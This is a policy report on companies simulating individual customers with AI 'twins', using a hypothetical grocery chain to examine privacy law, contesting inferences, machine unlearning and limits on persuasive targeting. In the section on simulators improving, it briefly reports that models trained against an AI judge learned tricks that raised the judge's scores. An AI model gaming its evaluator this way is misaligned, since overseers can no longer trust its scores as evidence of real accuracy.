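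If the Commission follows that view, a grocer that collected its till log honestly runs little risk of FTC action merely for building twins, however intimate their answers. The FTC would look at how the grocer got the data and what it had promised. European law goes much further and treats each inference as personal data. A later Commission could close that gap, and an order can last long after the commissioners who approved it have left.

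Model deletion may also have become less likely, since the FTC's announcements of the GM and OkCupid settlements don't mention it. But the FTC has required it under chairs from both parties, including a Republican in the Cambridge Analytica order, so a company would be unwise to treat the remedy as obsolete.

### When a company sells its users' data

A company's promises can also fail when someone else buys it. Character.AI, which lets people chat with artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users had told these characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. By mid-October, 40 attorneys general had asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale (Illinois Attorney General (2026), in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). A draft sale contract in early November included none of the nine conditions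 they had set (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

The signed contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the first bidder for the platform, required a court order moving the chats without anyone's further consent. In the contract, Character.AI made some privacy promises that expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules after that (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

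Forty-two attorneys general then objected to the sale of Character.AI user data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. It also included inferences, in the form of risk scores the company had assigned to some users. The states cited the privacy policy, which said that Character.AI did not sell personal information for money.

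Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the accounts and data of under-18s are excluded. A court still has to approve the sale, and hearings are due on 7 and 8 December.

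People who want to keep using the service benefit from continuity, but they could have been asked whether they wanted their chats to move, and the buyer could have agreed to keep the old promises. The sale also includes the AI models. If Character.AI trained any of them on minors' chats, excluding the minors' accounts won't remove what the models learned.

When the genetic-testing company 23andMe prepared to sell its customers' data in bankruptcy in 2025, FTC Chairman Ferguson (2025) wrote to the officials overseeing the case that the company's privacy promises must be kept and that any buyer should expressly agree to follow them. His position was easier to defend because 23andMe had told customers that its privacy policy would still apply after a sale. The letter was not a ruling, however, and a company that had reserved the right to transfer all its customers' data would be in a stronger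 position to refuse.

Such a sale would be more troubling if it included customer twins, because a buyer of the grocery chain could ask them questions that the chain had promised never to ask. The chain should commit now to deleting each member's twin before any sale unless that member agrees to the transfer, and it should make that commitment binding on a buyer.

### Testing the grocery chain's privacy notice

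Suppose the chain's American members joined under this notice:

> We use your purchases to award points, choose offers for you and improve our service. We remove your name before we analyse them. We share your information only with companies that help us run the scheme. If you close your account, we delete your data.

"Improve our service" probably covers testing a chatbot on old complaints. The other promises are riskier.

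| Promise | How the simulator could break it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Choose offers for you | Twins identify members who would stay without a discount, and the chain withdraws it | None close; the FTC would have to argue that the notice misled by omission |
| Remove your name | The chain keeps a code that links each twin to a member's card | Cambridge Analytica |
| Share only with companies that help run the scheme | The vendor uses the records to train a model for other retailers | OkCupid |
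| Delete your data | The member's profile, adapter or simulated conversations remain | Everalbum |

Most members would read "choose offers for you" as a benefit, though a lawyer for the chain could argue that it allows the chain to offer less as well as more. The price members pay is plainly material to them. The FTC made a similar point about incomplete disclosure in October 2026, when it warned 24 healthcare companies that a price can be deceptive if it leaves out part of the cost (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*).

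An unfairness case over discounts would be less certain. If 12,000 American members each lost $3 a week, together they would pay nearly $1.9 million more a year, which is substantial. They couldn't reasonably avoid a loss they didn't know about. The chain could reply that nobody is entitled to a discount, that members can shop elsewhere, and that the savings pay for better offers to others. The FTC would have to weigh those benefits against the loss, and the current Commission might prefer to allege deception.

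The chain should correct the notice before it builds anything, and describe simulation on the sign-up screen as well as in the full policy. It should get express consent to use purchases it has already recorded wherever the new use conflicts with an earlier promise. This requirement also applies to the first choice on its consent form, which lets the chain train a shared model unless the member opts out. An opt-out may be enough for future purchases if the new notice is clear, but it is a poor way to undo a promise that members have already relied on.

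## Answering a person who contests a simulation of themselves

Suppose a member of the grocery chain notices that her nappy coupons have stopped. She has read that shops test prices on simulations of their customers, so she writes to customer service: "Do you have a simulation of me? What does it show about me? It is wrong. Stop simulating me and delete it."

The customer has no children, but she bought nappies for her sister every week in the spring. The chain's till log shows that someone used her card for these purchases. Her stored profile lists her as probably having a baby. The pricing team's log shows that staff queried her simulated twin on whether she would keep buying nappies at a 10% higher price, and its output was yes. Her purchases also helped to train the chain's population model.

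The GDPR gives her a different right for each part of her message. The chain has one month to answer, plus two more if the request is complex. If it refuses any part, it must give its reasons and tell her she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

### Finding out what the twin said

Article 15 entitles her to know whether the chain processes her personal data and to receive a copy. The chain must also tell her what it uses the data for, where they came from and who has received them. She doesn't have to give a reason for asking. The chain therefore needs to answer her first question with a plain yes and explain that staff use software to predict how she would react to prices.

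The copy must include her profile and the twin's logged answer as well as her purchases, because all of these are personal data. The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of a credit profile in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a poor risk. When she asked about the assessment, the agency sent her information suggesting her credit was very good. The Court held that if the agency had failed to give CK the profile it had actually used, she could get it through her ordinary right of access.

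The main dispute was how much the agency had to explain. It had told CK only that it gave certain facts about her equal weight. The Court held that she was entitled to understand "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A formula or a list of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't make sense of either. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

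But the Court was interpreting a rule about automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and losing a nappy coupon probably isn't significant enough. The chain must show the member her twin's output, but it might not have to explain why the twin produced it.

The chain should explain the twin's answer anyway, since the customer can't easily contest it without knowing what produced it. The chain can follow the Court's suggestion by changing one part of her record and asking the question again. It should ask many times with each version of the record, because a language model may answer differently each time. Suppose the twin accepts the higher price in 41 of 50 runs with the nappies in her record and in 12 of 50 runs without them. The chain can then tell her that the nappies largely produced the prediction. Asking the twin for its reasons won't help, because the language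 model would write something plausible in her voice that might have little to do with how it reached the answer.

The chain's vendor may object that its prompts or methods are trade secrets. Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access on that ground, but the Court of Justice ruled that the law could not do this. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The chain should make sure its contract with the vendor allows it to hand over this material.

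The right of access has other limits. The member has no right to a copy of answers that the twin could give but hasn't given. The chain also can't show her simulated conversations that it has deleted. Deleting them protects members' privacy but destroys the evidence of what staff asked. The chain could keep a log of the questions for a year, and keep the answers too whenever it has used them to decide something about a member. If her household shares the card, the chain may also have to leave out purchases that it knows were her husband's, though it can't use his privacy as a reason to send her nothing.

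Bonagiri and colleagues want people to have more control than this. Their patient, Diego, should be able to find out whether his clinic runs simulations of him, which records it uses and whether anyone outside his care sees the results. The chain could go further and let members question their own twins in the app.

### Correcting a record, an inference or a simulated answer

Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate personal data and fill gaps in it, if necessary by adding a statement. How much this helps depends on what is wrong.

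If a till error had put a stranger's shopping on the member's card, the chain would have to correct the log. It should then rebuild her profile, delete any answers the twin gave based on the old one, and tell the vendor to do the same. But the log is accurate about the nappies, because someone did scan her card and buy them. The mistake was to infer that they were for her own baby.

The chain might defend the inference by pointing to the word "probably". Most people who buy nappies every week do have a baby, and she is an exception. The Article 29 Working Party accepted a similar argument in its guidelines on profiling. If a doctor's computer puts a patient in a group that is likely to develop heart disease, the classification isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never gets it. He can still add a statement to his record.

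That argument is weaker for the inference drawn from the nappies. The patient's illness was a future possibility, whereas the member either has a baby or doesn't, and she has told the chain that she doesn't. In *Nowak*, the case about the exam script, the Court of Justice said that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation holds the data. The chain holds this inference to treat her as a parent, and the inference is wrong for that purpose. The chain should replace it and mark the correction as coming from her. Otherwise, the next automatic update may restore the inference based on the same nappies.

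The twin's answer about the price rise is harder to call inaccurate, because nobody can check it against anything that has happened. The member may be certain that she wouldn't pay 10% more, but people don't always predict their own behaviour well. She also has a reason to deny that she would pay it, since admitting it could cost her a discount. But the poor results of the Columbia twins give the chain little reason to trust its own twin over her.

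In *Nowak*, the Court said that a candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam. But an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up the scripts or the comments didn't record what the examiner thought. By analogy, the case suggests that the member can insist that the chain accurately log the twin's answers and the records used to produce them, but she probably can't make the chain replace a prediction with the answer she prefers.

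She can object much more strongly if staff record the prediction as "customer says she would pay 10% more". The chain must correct that entry, because she never said so. The chain should label every stored answer as a simulation, date it, and add a note if the member disputes it.

Editing a stored answer doesn't change the simulator, so the twin may repeat the same answer when staff ask again in different words. The chain can add the member's correction to her profile and then ask the twin the question in several ways to check that the correction changes its answers.

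### Proposals to make companies justify their predictions

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law protects inferences less well than the data people provide, even though inferences may affect people more. They propose stronger rules for high-risk inferences, such as those that invade someone's privacy or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable.

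This would help the member because she wouldn't have to prove how she would react to a price that nobody has charged her. The chain, which alone has the evidence, would have to show that it had good reason to trust the prediction. The proposal would also cover predictions that are accurate but objectionable. For example, a twin might accurately predict which wording would sell wine to a member who was trying to drink less, but the chain would struggle to justify the purpose.

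One objection is that "reasonable" is vague and would let regulators second-guess ordinary business judgements. Accuracy tests against simple baselines would give regulators a firmer standard, at least for reliability. A harder problem is that a method can be reasonable overall and still be wrong about a particular person. If the chain's inferences about babies are right nine times out of ten, the method may pass even if a wrong inference loses the member her coupons. A duty to be reliable could also encourage companies to collect more data. Because the proposal covers only high-risk inferences, it would leave out most of what a grocer's twins predict.

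In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban focus on procedure. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but barely specifies how. Kaminski and Urban compare existing systems for resolving disputes, some with detailed rules and others with only broad standards. Some give people a legal basis for winning as well as a way to complain. One model is the American law on credit-card billing errors, which sets deadlines for the card company and lets the customer withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The grocery chain's equivalent would be to restore the member's coupons while it investigates.

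Critics can reply that a right to contest puts the work on the person who has been wronged. Members who don't know they have a twin will never complain, and those who do complain are likely to have more time and confidence than the rest. The workload for the company is moderate. If 1% of the chain's 300,000 members contested something and each case took 20 minutes, staff would spend 1,000 hours on them.

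A complaint also corrects only one record unless the company looks for the cause of the error. After hearing about the sister's nappies, the chain should search for other members whose only sign of a baby is a few months of nappy purchases. That would also help people who never complain, which is the best answer to the critics.

### Making the chain stop

The member's strongest right is in Article 21, which lets her object at any time, without giving a reason, to the use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The chain must then stop using her data this way, whatever its reasons for continuing. This clearly covers using her twin to choose which offers to send her. A coupon is a marketing message and the chain is choosing who receives it, so it would be unconvincing for the chain to argue that withdrawing one is a pricing decision and not marketing.

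It is less clear whether the same right covers simulating her to choose one slogan for everybody. That test helps prepare a marketing campaign, but the chain isn't using it to select anything for her in particular. The safest course is to leave her out of the test.

For other uses based on legitimate interests, such as testing the chatbot on her old complaint, she has to give reasons relating to her own situation. The chain must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. One person's withdrawal hardly changes what the chain can learn about a group, and if the simulation works just as well without her, the chain can't easily claim a compelling need to include her. If the chain relies on her consent instead, she can simply withdraw it.

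She may be able to stop the chain from using her twin while it considers her complaint. Under Article 18, someone who disputes the accuracy of data can require that a company only store the data, not use it, until the company has checked it. The same applies while a company considers whether its grounds outweigh an objection. The chain should therefore be able to suspend a twin on the day a complaint arrives.

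The chain adds the member's code to a block list that its software checks before building any prompt, and the vendor does the same. Someone should then try to run her twin and confirm that the attempt fails. The chain has to keep a minimal record of her objection, or the next import of loyalty data would recreate the twin.

She can also object to the chain labelling her card "tight-budget family" for marketing, but not to a shelf price that everyone pays, even if the chain set it by simulating other people.

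### Deleting her records

Article 17 requires the chain to erase her data if she has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground applies, if her objection succeeds, if the chain no longer needs the data, or if the chain processed it unlawfully. Exceptions include records the chain must keep for tax and data it needs for a legal claim, so it may have to keep some receipts, but it can't continue to use them for a twin.

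The chain can easily delete everything except the population model, provided the vendor deletes its copies too. Backups take longer, but the chain can let them expire on a fixed schedule and delete the data again if it restores one.

The GDPR doesn't mention model weights, so her right to have her influence removed from the population model depends on whether its weights still contain personal data about her. If they do, the chain can retrain the model without her records or try to change the existing weights so that they no longer reflect her. Researchers call both approaches *machine unlearning*.

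### Retraining the model without her

Retraining from scratch is the most reliable method. The chain deletes her records from the training set and retrains from a version of the model that was never trained on them, so the new weights can't retain anything from them. For the largest language models, this costs far too much to do each time someone asks.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster way to delete a person's data than full retraining. They divide the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers by vote. If someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard contains that person's data. The company also trains each model on one slice of its shard at a time and saves a copy after each slice, so it can restart from the last copy made before it added the person's data. On a data set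 of shoppers' purchases, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining.

The saving shrinks as more people ask. If *k* people chosen at random want to leave a model with *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

Suppose the chain has 20 shards, a full training run takes 20 hours, and 30 members ask for deletion each month. Ignoring the saved slices, the monthly training time would be:

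| Method | Handling each request separately | Handling all 30 together |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 600 hours | 20 hours |
| Retraining only the affected shards | 30 hours | About 16 hours |

Once the chain collects requests into a monthly batch, sharding saves only about four hours. A monthly schedule also roughly fits the GDPR's deadline for answering requests, so regular full retraining is probably the better choice for a small model like Amity's Large Behavior Model.

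Sharding also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less data. Koch and Soll (2023) found that accuracy drops mainly for classes with few examples. In a grocery chain, those might be members with unusual diets. The method is also awkward for language models, which usually start with one long training stage on everyone's data. A company can shard the adapters it adds later, but the underlying model would still have learned from the member's purchases.

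### Trying to make a trained model forget

With *approximate unlearning*, a company keeps the trained model and adjusts its weights. One common technique trains the model to assign lower probability to the person's records, while continuing to train it on other people's records to preserve what it learned from them. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but it is difficult to tell whether the unlearning has worked.

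To test methods for removing what a language model has learned about a person, Maini and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, trained models on questions and answers about them, and then tried to remove the information about some of them. Because the authors were fictional, the models couldn't have learned about them anywhere else. When the researchers compared the results with models never trained on the removed authors, none of the methods they tried came close enough to count as effective.

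Shi and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods for making language models forget news articles and books. Most reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that forgotten material can come back after *quantisation*, a routine way of compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Models that had kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose had 83% of it after quantisation.

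These experiments are two years old, and newer methods may do better. They tested facts and passages of text, and one shopper's purchases may leave less of a trace in a model than a book does. But they show that a model can stop giving an answer but still contain the information behind it. A company that uses approximate unlearning should compare the result with a model retrained without the person, run the same attacks on both, and repeat the test after compressing both models.

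The member can't verify the deletion by examining the weights. Thudi and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the same weights can result from training with or without a particular record, so she or a regulator would have to check the chain's training logs.

If the chain rents a model and puts members' records only in the prompts, it avoids most of this work. That is a practical reason to prefer prompting to training when both are accurate enough.

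### What she could demand in four American states

If the member lived in the United States, her rights to contest a prediction would depend on her state and the kind of decision. Four states have relevant rules, though the new duties in two of them don't begin until January 2027.

| State | Start date | Decisions covered | What a person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2027 | Financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare | An explanation, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
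| Minnesota | 31 July 2025 | Those, plus insurance, criminal justice and access to essential goods or services | The reasons, what would have changed the result, and a new assessment if the data were wrong |
| Connecticut | 1 July 2026 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about jobs or housing | The reasons and a review of the data; a new assessment only for housing |
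| Colorado | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Education, employment, homes, financial services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services | Correction of facts, and human review where commercially reasonable |

California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) leave groceries off the list of significant decisions and expressly exclude advertising. An earlier version would have covered "essential goods or services", according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The final rules would apply to the chain if, for instance, it let a simulator decide which members could pay in instalments.

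In that case, the company would have to tell the member the specific purpose it used the system for, how the system used her data and how the output affected the decision. Under the regulations, "to improve our services" doesn't count as a specific purpose. The company can leave out trade secrets and, unlike in the EU, doesn't have to give them to a regulator or court first. The agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), confirms the January start date.

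Californians already have general rights to see, correct and delete their data, and these apply to a grocery chain. The right to deletion, though, covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. The chain would have to delete the member's purchase records, but it could argue that it may keep the label "probably has a baby" because it inferred that itself.

Minnesota's law comes closest to answering the member's complaint. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, people can "question the result of the profiling" and learn why it led to the decision and, where feasible, what they could have done, or could do in future, to get a different decision. If the company used inaccurate data, it must correct the data and reassess the decision. The Minnesota Attorney General's *MCDPA Template Letter* provides wording for this request. A company has 45 days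 to reply, can extend that once by another 45, and must offer an internal appeal if it refuses.

All this applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq lists access to essential goods or services among them, which could matter if the chain closed the account of someone with no other shop nearby, but losing a coupon doesn't stop a member from buying essentials such as nappies. Minnesotans can also opt out of targeted advertising, but the law defines this as advertising based on people's activity across other companies' websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover a grocer's offers based on its own till log. The member therefore has much less than the unconditional right to object that she would have in Europe.

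Connecticut's amended law gives her the best chance of finding out what the chain has inferred. According to the National Law Review, people there can now see the inferences a company has made about them, including marketing profiles. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year* explains that the right to opt out of profiling, which used to cover only "solely" automated decisions, now covers "any" automated decision. A company can therefore no longer avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve the result, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert* also notes. The right to question a result is similar to Minnesota's, except that only people contesting housing decisions can make the company rerun the analysis with corrected data.

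In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with the narrower *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law excludes advertising, marketing and product recommendations. It covers charging people different prices only where this could seriously limit access to a service the law lists, and food is not listed.

Even for decisions the Colorado law covers, a company doesn't have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A person could correct a record that wrongly says she has a baby, but not the prediction that she would pay more. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)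 warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start.

None of the four laws would let the member contest the loss of her coupons as a decision. She would do better to use her general rights to see and correct her data, and in Connecticut those should let her find the mistake about the baby.

### Why laws on digital replicas don't cover her decisions

Several American states have passed laws against unauthorised AI copies of people, and the member might expect one of them to help. According to an IAPP overview, a California law covers contracts that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness in place of work the person would have done. Such a contract may be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, unless a lawyer or union represented the person. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting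 voiceprints or facial geometry, and people can sue for up to $5,000 per violation. Other states have extended the *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, to digital replicas.

These laws protect the features by which other people recognise someone. The member's twin has no face or voice, and a stranger who read its answers about nappy prices could not tell whom it copied. The laws also mainly address cases where someone uses a replica to deceive an audience or take a performer's work. Only the chain's staff see the twin, and they know it is a simulation.

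Such laws would be hard to extend to the way a person decides. Thousands of shoppers react to a price rise in the same way, so no one can claim that reaction as theirs alone. A broad ban on imitating someone's reasoning could also apply to a novelist, or to a shopkeeper who knows what his regulars will say.

Still, California's concern about replaced work also applies to market research. The chain may pay a member for one interview and never pay her for another, because her twin can answer later questionnaires. Her agreement with the chain could be as vague as the performers' contracts that California wanted to prevent. The chain should follow the California rule voluntarily and list the intended uses in every panel member's contract. The replica and biometric laws themselves could apply if the chain gave the twins members' real voices, for example by copying them from recorded calls to test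 a telephone chatbot.

### The chain's answer to the member

For a member in the EU, the chain could work through her message like this:

| Request | Right | What the chain can do | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you simulate me?" | Article 15: confirmation and purposes | Search for her code in the profiles, prompts, logs and training sets, including the vendor's | She has to know or suspect enough to ask |
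| "What does it say?" | Article 15: a copy of her data | Send her the profile and the stored answers, with the questions | Deleted answers, and answers to questions nobody has asked |
| "Why does it say that?" | Article 15, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Change parts of her record and show her how the answer changes | Required only for significant automated decisions |
| "I have no baby." | Article 16: correction | Replace the inference, mark her correction as permanent and rebuild the profile | The chain may claim that "probably" was accurate |
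| "I would not pay more." | Article 16: an added statement | Label the answer as a disputed simulation and stop relying on it | She probably can't make the chain change a prediction |
| "Stop." | Article 21, and Article 18 while the chain checks | Freeze the twin at once, then block her code permanently | Prices set for everyone after simulating other people |
| "Delete my twin." | Article 17: erasure | Delete the profile, prompts, answers and any personal adapter | Receipts that the chain must keep by law |
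| "Remove me from the model." | Article 17, if the weights contain her personal data | Leave her out of the next monthly retraining | Approximate unlearning is unreliable, and the model can still predict people like her |

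## Limiting and overseeing use as simulators become more accurate

A company with an accurate simulator can try many messages or prices on simulated customers and use only the one that works best. An employee of the grocery chain might think of five slogans for the weekly offers, while software could write a hundred and test them all on simulated members the same morning. The chain could also use this method to find the largest price rise that members would accept, or the version of the refund page that would make most of them give up.

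### Trying a hundred messages and sending one

Suppose the real effects of different messages on sales follow a bell curve, and so do the effects that the simulator predicts. If the chain sends the message with the highest predicted effect, its expected gain over an average message is

expected true gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

where *r* is the correlation between simulated and real effects across messages, and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the real effects. The last term, *m*, is the highest value to expect among *n* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

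In the simulation, the winning message scores about *m* standard deviations above average. Only a fraction *r* of that lead carries over to real members, and multiplying by *s* converts it into percentage points. The table shows the expected gain using invented values for the correlations and a spread of one percentage point, which is also invented.

| Correlation across messages | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
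|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.6 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |

Tripling the correlation triples the gain, while testing ten times as many messages adds little. If the chain sends the best of 100 messages to all 300,000 members, it gains roughly 1,500 extra purchases at a correlation of 0.2 and 4,500 at 0.6. A better simulator therefore gives the chain more influence even if its staff work as before.

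This *r* differs from the correlation across people that the Columbia team measured, because a simulator might rank slogans well even if it can't distinguish between members. The closest published figure is probably the 0.64 that Shopify's researchers found across 20 redesigned shops, although they compared one change per shop rather than a hundred slogans for the same customers.

The formula probably overstates the gain. Many of a hundred machine-written slogans will be near copies of one another, so they count as fewer than a hundred separate draws. The winning slogan may also score well because of a quirk of the language model that real shoppers don't share.

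The chain could get a similar gain without a simulator. If it sent each of 100 messages to 3,000 members and about 10% of them responded, each result would have a sampling error of about 0.55 percentage points, which is equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.9. But the test would take the entire membership, and every message would reach some members, who would probably complain about the misleading ones. In a simulation, nobody outside the company sees the 99 rejected messages.

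Simulators are also improving. For *ODYSSIM* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a small open model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public data sets to correct the agreeable tone that makes chatbots poor imitations of people. On a test of how users react to an AI agent, the model scored 93.2 for matching human reactions, while real users scored 93.5. But it came first or joint first on only 8 of 23 tasks, and realistic reactions in conversation don't guarantee a high correlation between simulated and real responses across advertisements. The team also found that training against an AI judge taught models tricks that raised the judge's scores, so a vendor's claim that its twins seem human to another AI is weak evidence that they are accurate.

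### How much difference wording makes

A simulator gives a company little influence if all messages work about equally well (a small *s* in the formula). Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much AI-written text can change what people think or do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI shifted people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

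The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. These findings matter more for the grocery chain's chatbot, which could give a member a dozen plausible reasons why the chain doesn't owe her a refund, than for its coupons, which have room for perhaps ten words.

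Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions but less so about shopping, because a member only has to stay persuaded until she buys something.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people hadn't asked for. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot the researchers had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The arguments moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, too little to rule out chance, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

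The covert version was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the group. A retailer, by contrast, can choose when to send an offer. But people whose conversations gave the chatbot more opportunities weren't persuaded any more than the rest, which suggests that brief mentions have little effect even when people see more of them.

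Participants were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, which gives a company a commercial reason for restraint. That reason is weaker for coupons, because a coupon that exploits information from a user's digital twin looks like any other coupon.

In both experiments, the researchers gave the AI its strategy or its target. They didn't use simulated audiences to choose the words, so the results can't show how much a simulator would add. The bank experiment with 330,000 customers comes closer to measuring this, but it couldn't separate the effect of the twins from the effect of more varied messages. The evidence justifies caution about long conversations with customers, but it doesn't justify assuming that a well-chosen slogan can make people buy anything.

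### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned two practices that a company might adopt unintentionally by selecting whatever works best. One is using AI to apply subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The other is using AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

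The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers effects as well as aims. If software picks the wording that sells the most on credit, and that wording works by frightening people in debt, the company can't defend itself by saying that nobody intended this. But the ban may not cover a member who is trying to drink less, because she doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of vulnerability unless her drinking amounts to a disability. The Act's explanatory text also says that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

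A company could also argue that a simulator does not itself manipulate anyone, because it only ranks slogans and an employee sends customers the top-ranked one. That argument would be unattractive if the company had used the simulator to find the most manipulative slogan, but no court has ruled on it. The bans on manipulation apply more clearly to a chatbot, which deals with customers directly.

The Act's other main rules apply to *high-risk* systems. The people who build or use these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, keep logs, test accuracy and arrange human oversight. The listed uses include hiring, education, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The list doesn't include groceries or advertising. The chain would probably come under these rules if it used twins to decide which members could pay in instalments. It couldn't rely on the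 Act's exemption for minor tasks, which excludes systems that profile people.

The bans already apply. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Rules on personalised prices

EU law already requires online retailers to tell customers when they have personalised a price by automated means, but not to explain how. EU equality law also restricts the use of characteristics such as race and gender in pricing, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* notes.

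On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would set stricter rules and replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling if it was reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would ban targeted advertising that uses sensitive data or knowingly targets minors. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people, which could cover a refund page that the chain chose because simulated members gave up on it.

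Traders wouldn't have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also gives companies an incentive not to check. A company with customer twins would find it harder to claim that it didn't know who was vulnerable. If a member's profile lists her as probably in debt, the chain may know enough for the ban on harmful pricing to apply.

The proposal is narrower than some people wanted. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), had asked the EU to prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling, with exceptions. According to the blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves this ban out. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues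 (2026) put off judging whether the proposal protects people well enough from personalised prices.

Parliament and the Council haven't yet taken positions. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected that the law could enter into force by late 2027. The rules would apply 12 months later, so on that timeline companies would have to comply from late 2028. The Commission could then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

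Since November 2025, New York State has required most businesses that set a personalised price with an algorithm to display a notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Shoppers who see the notice can go elsewhere, but they can't tell from it whether they are paying more or less than other people.

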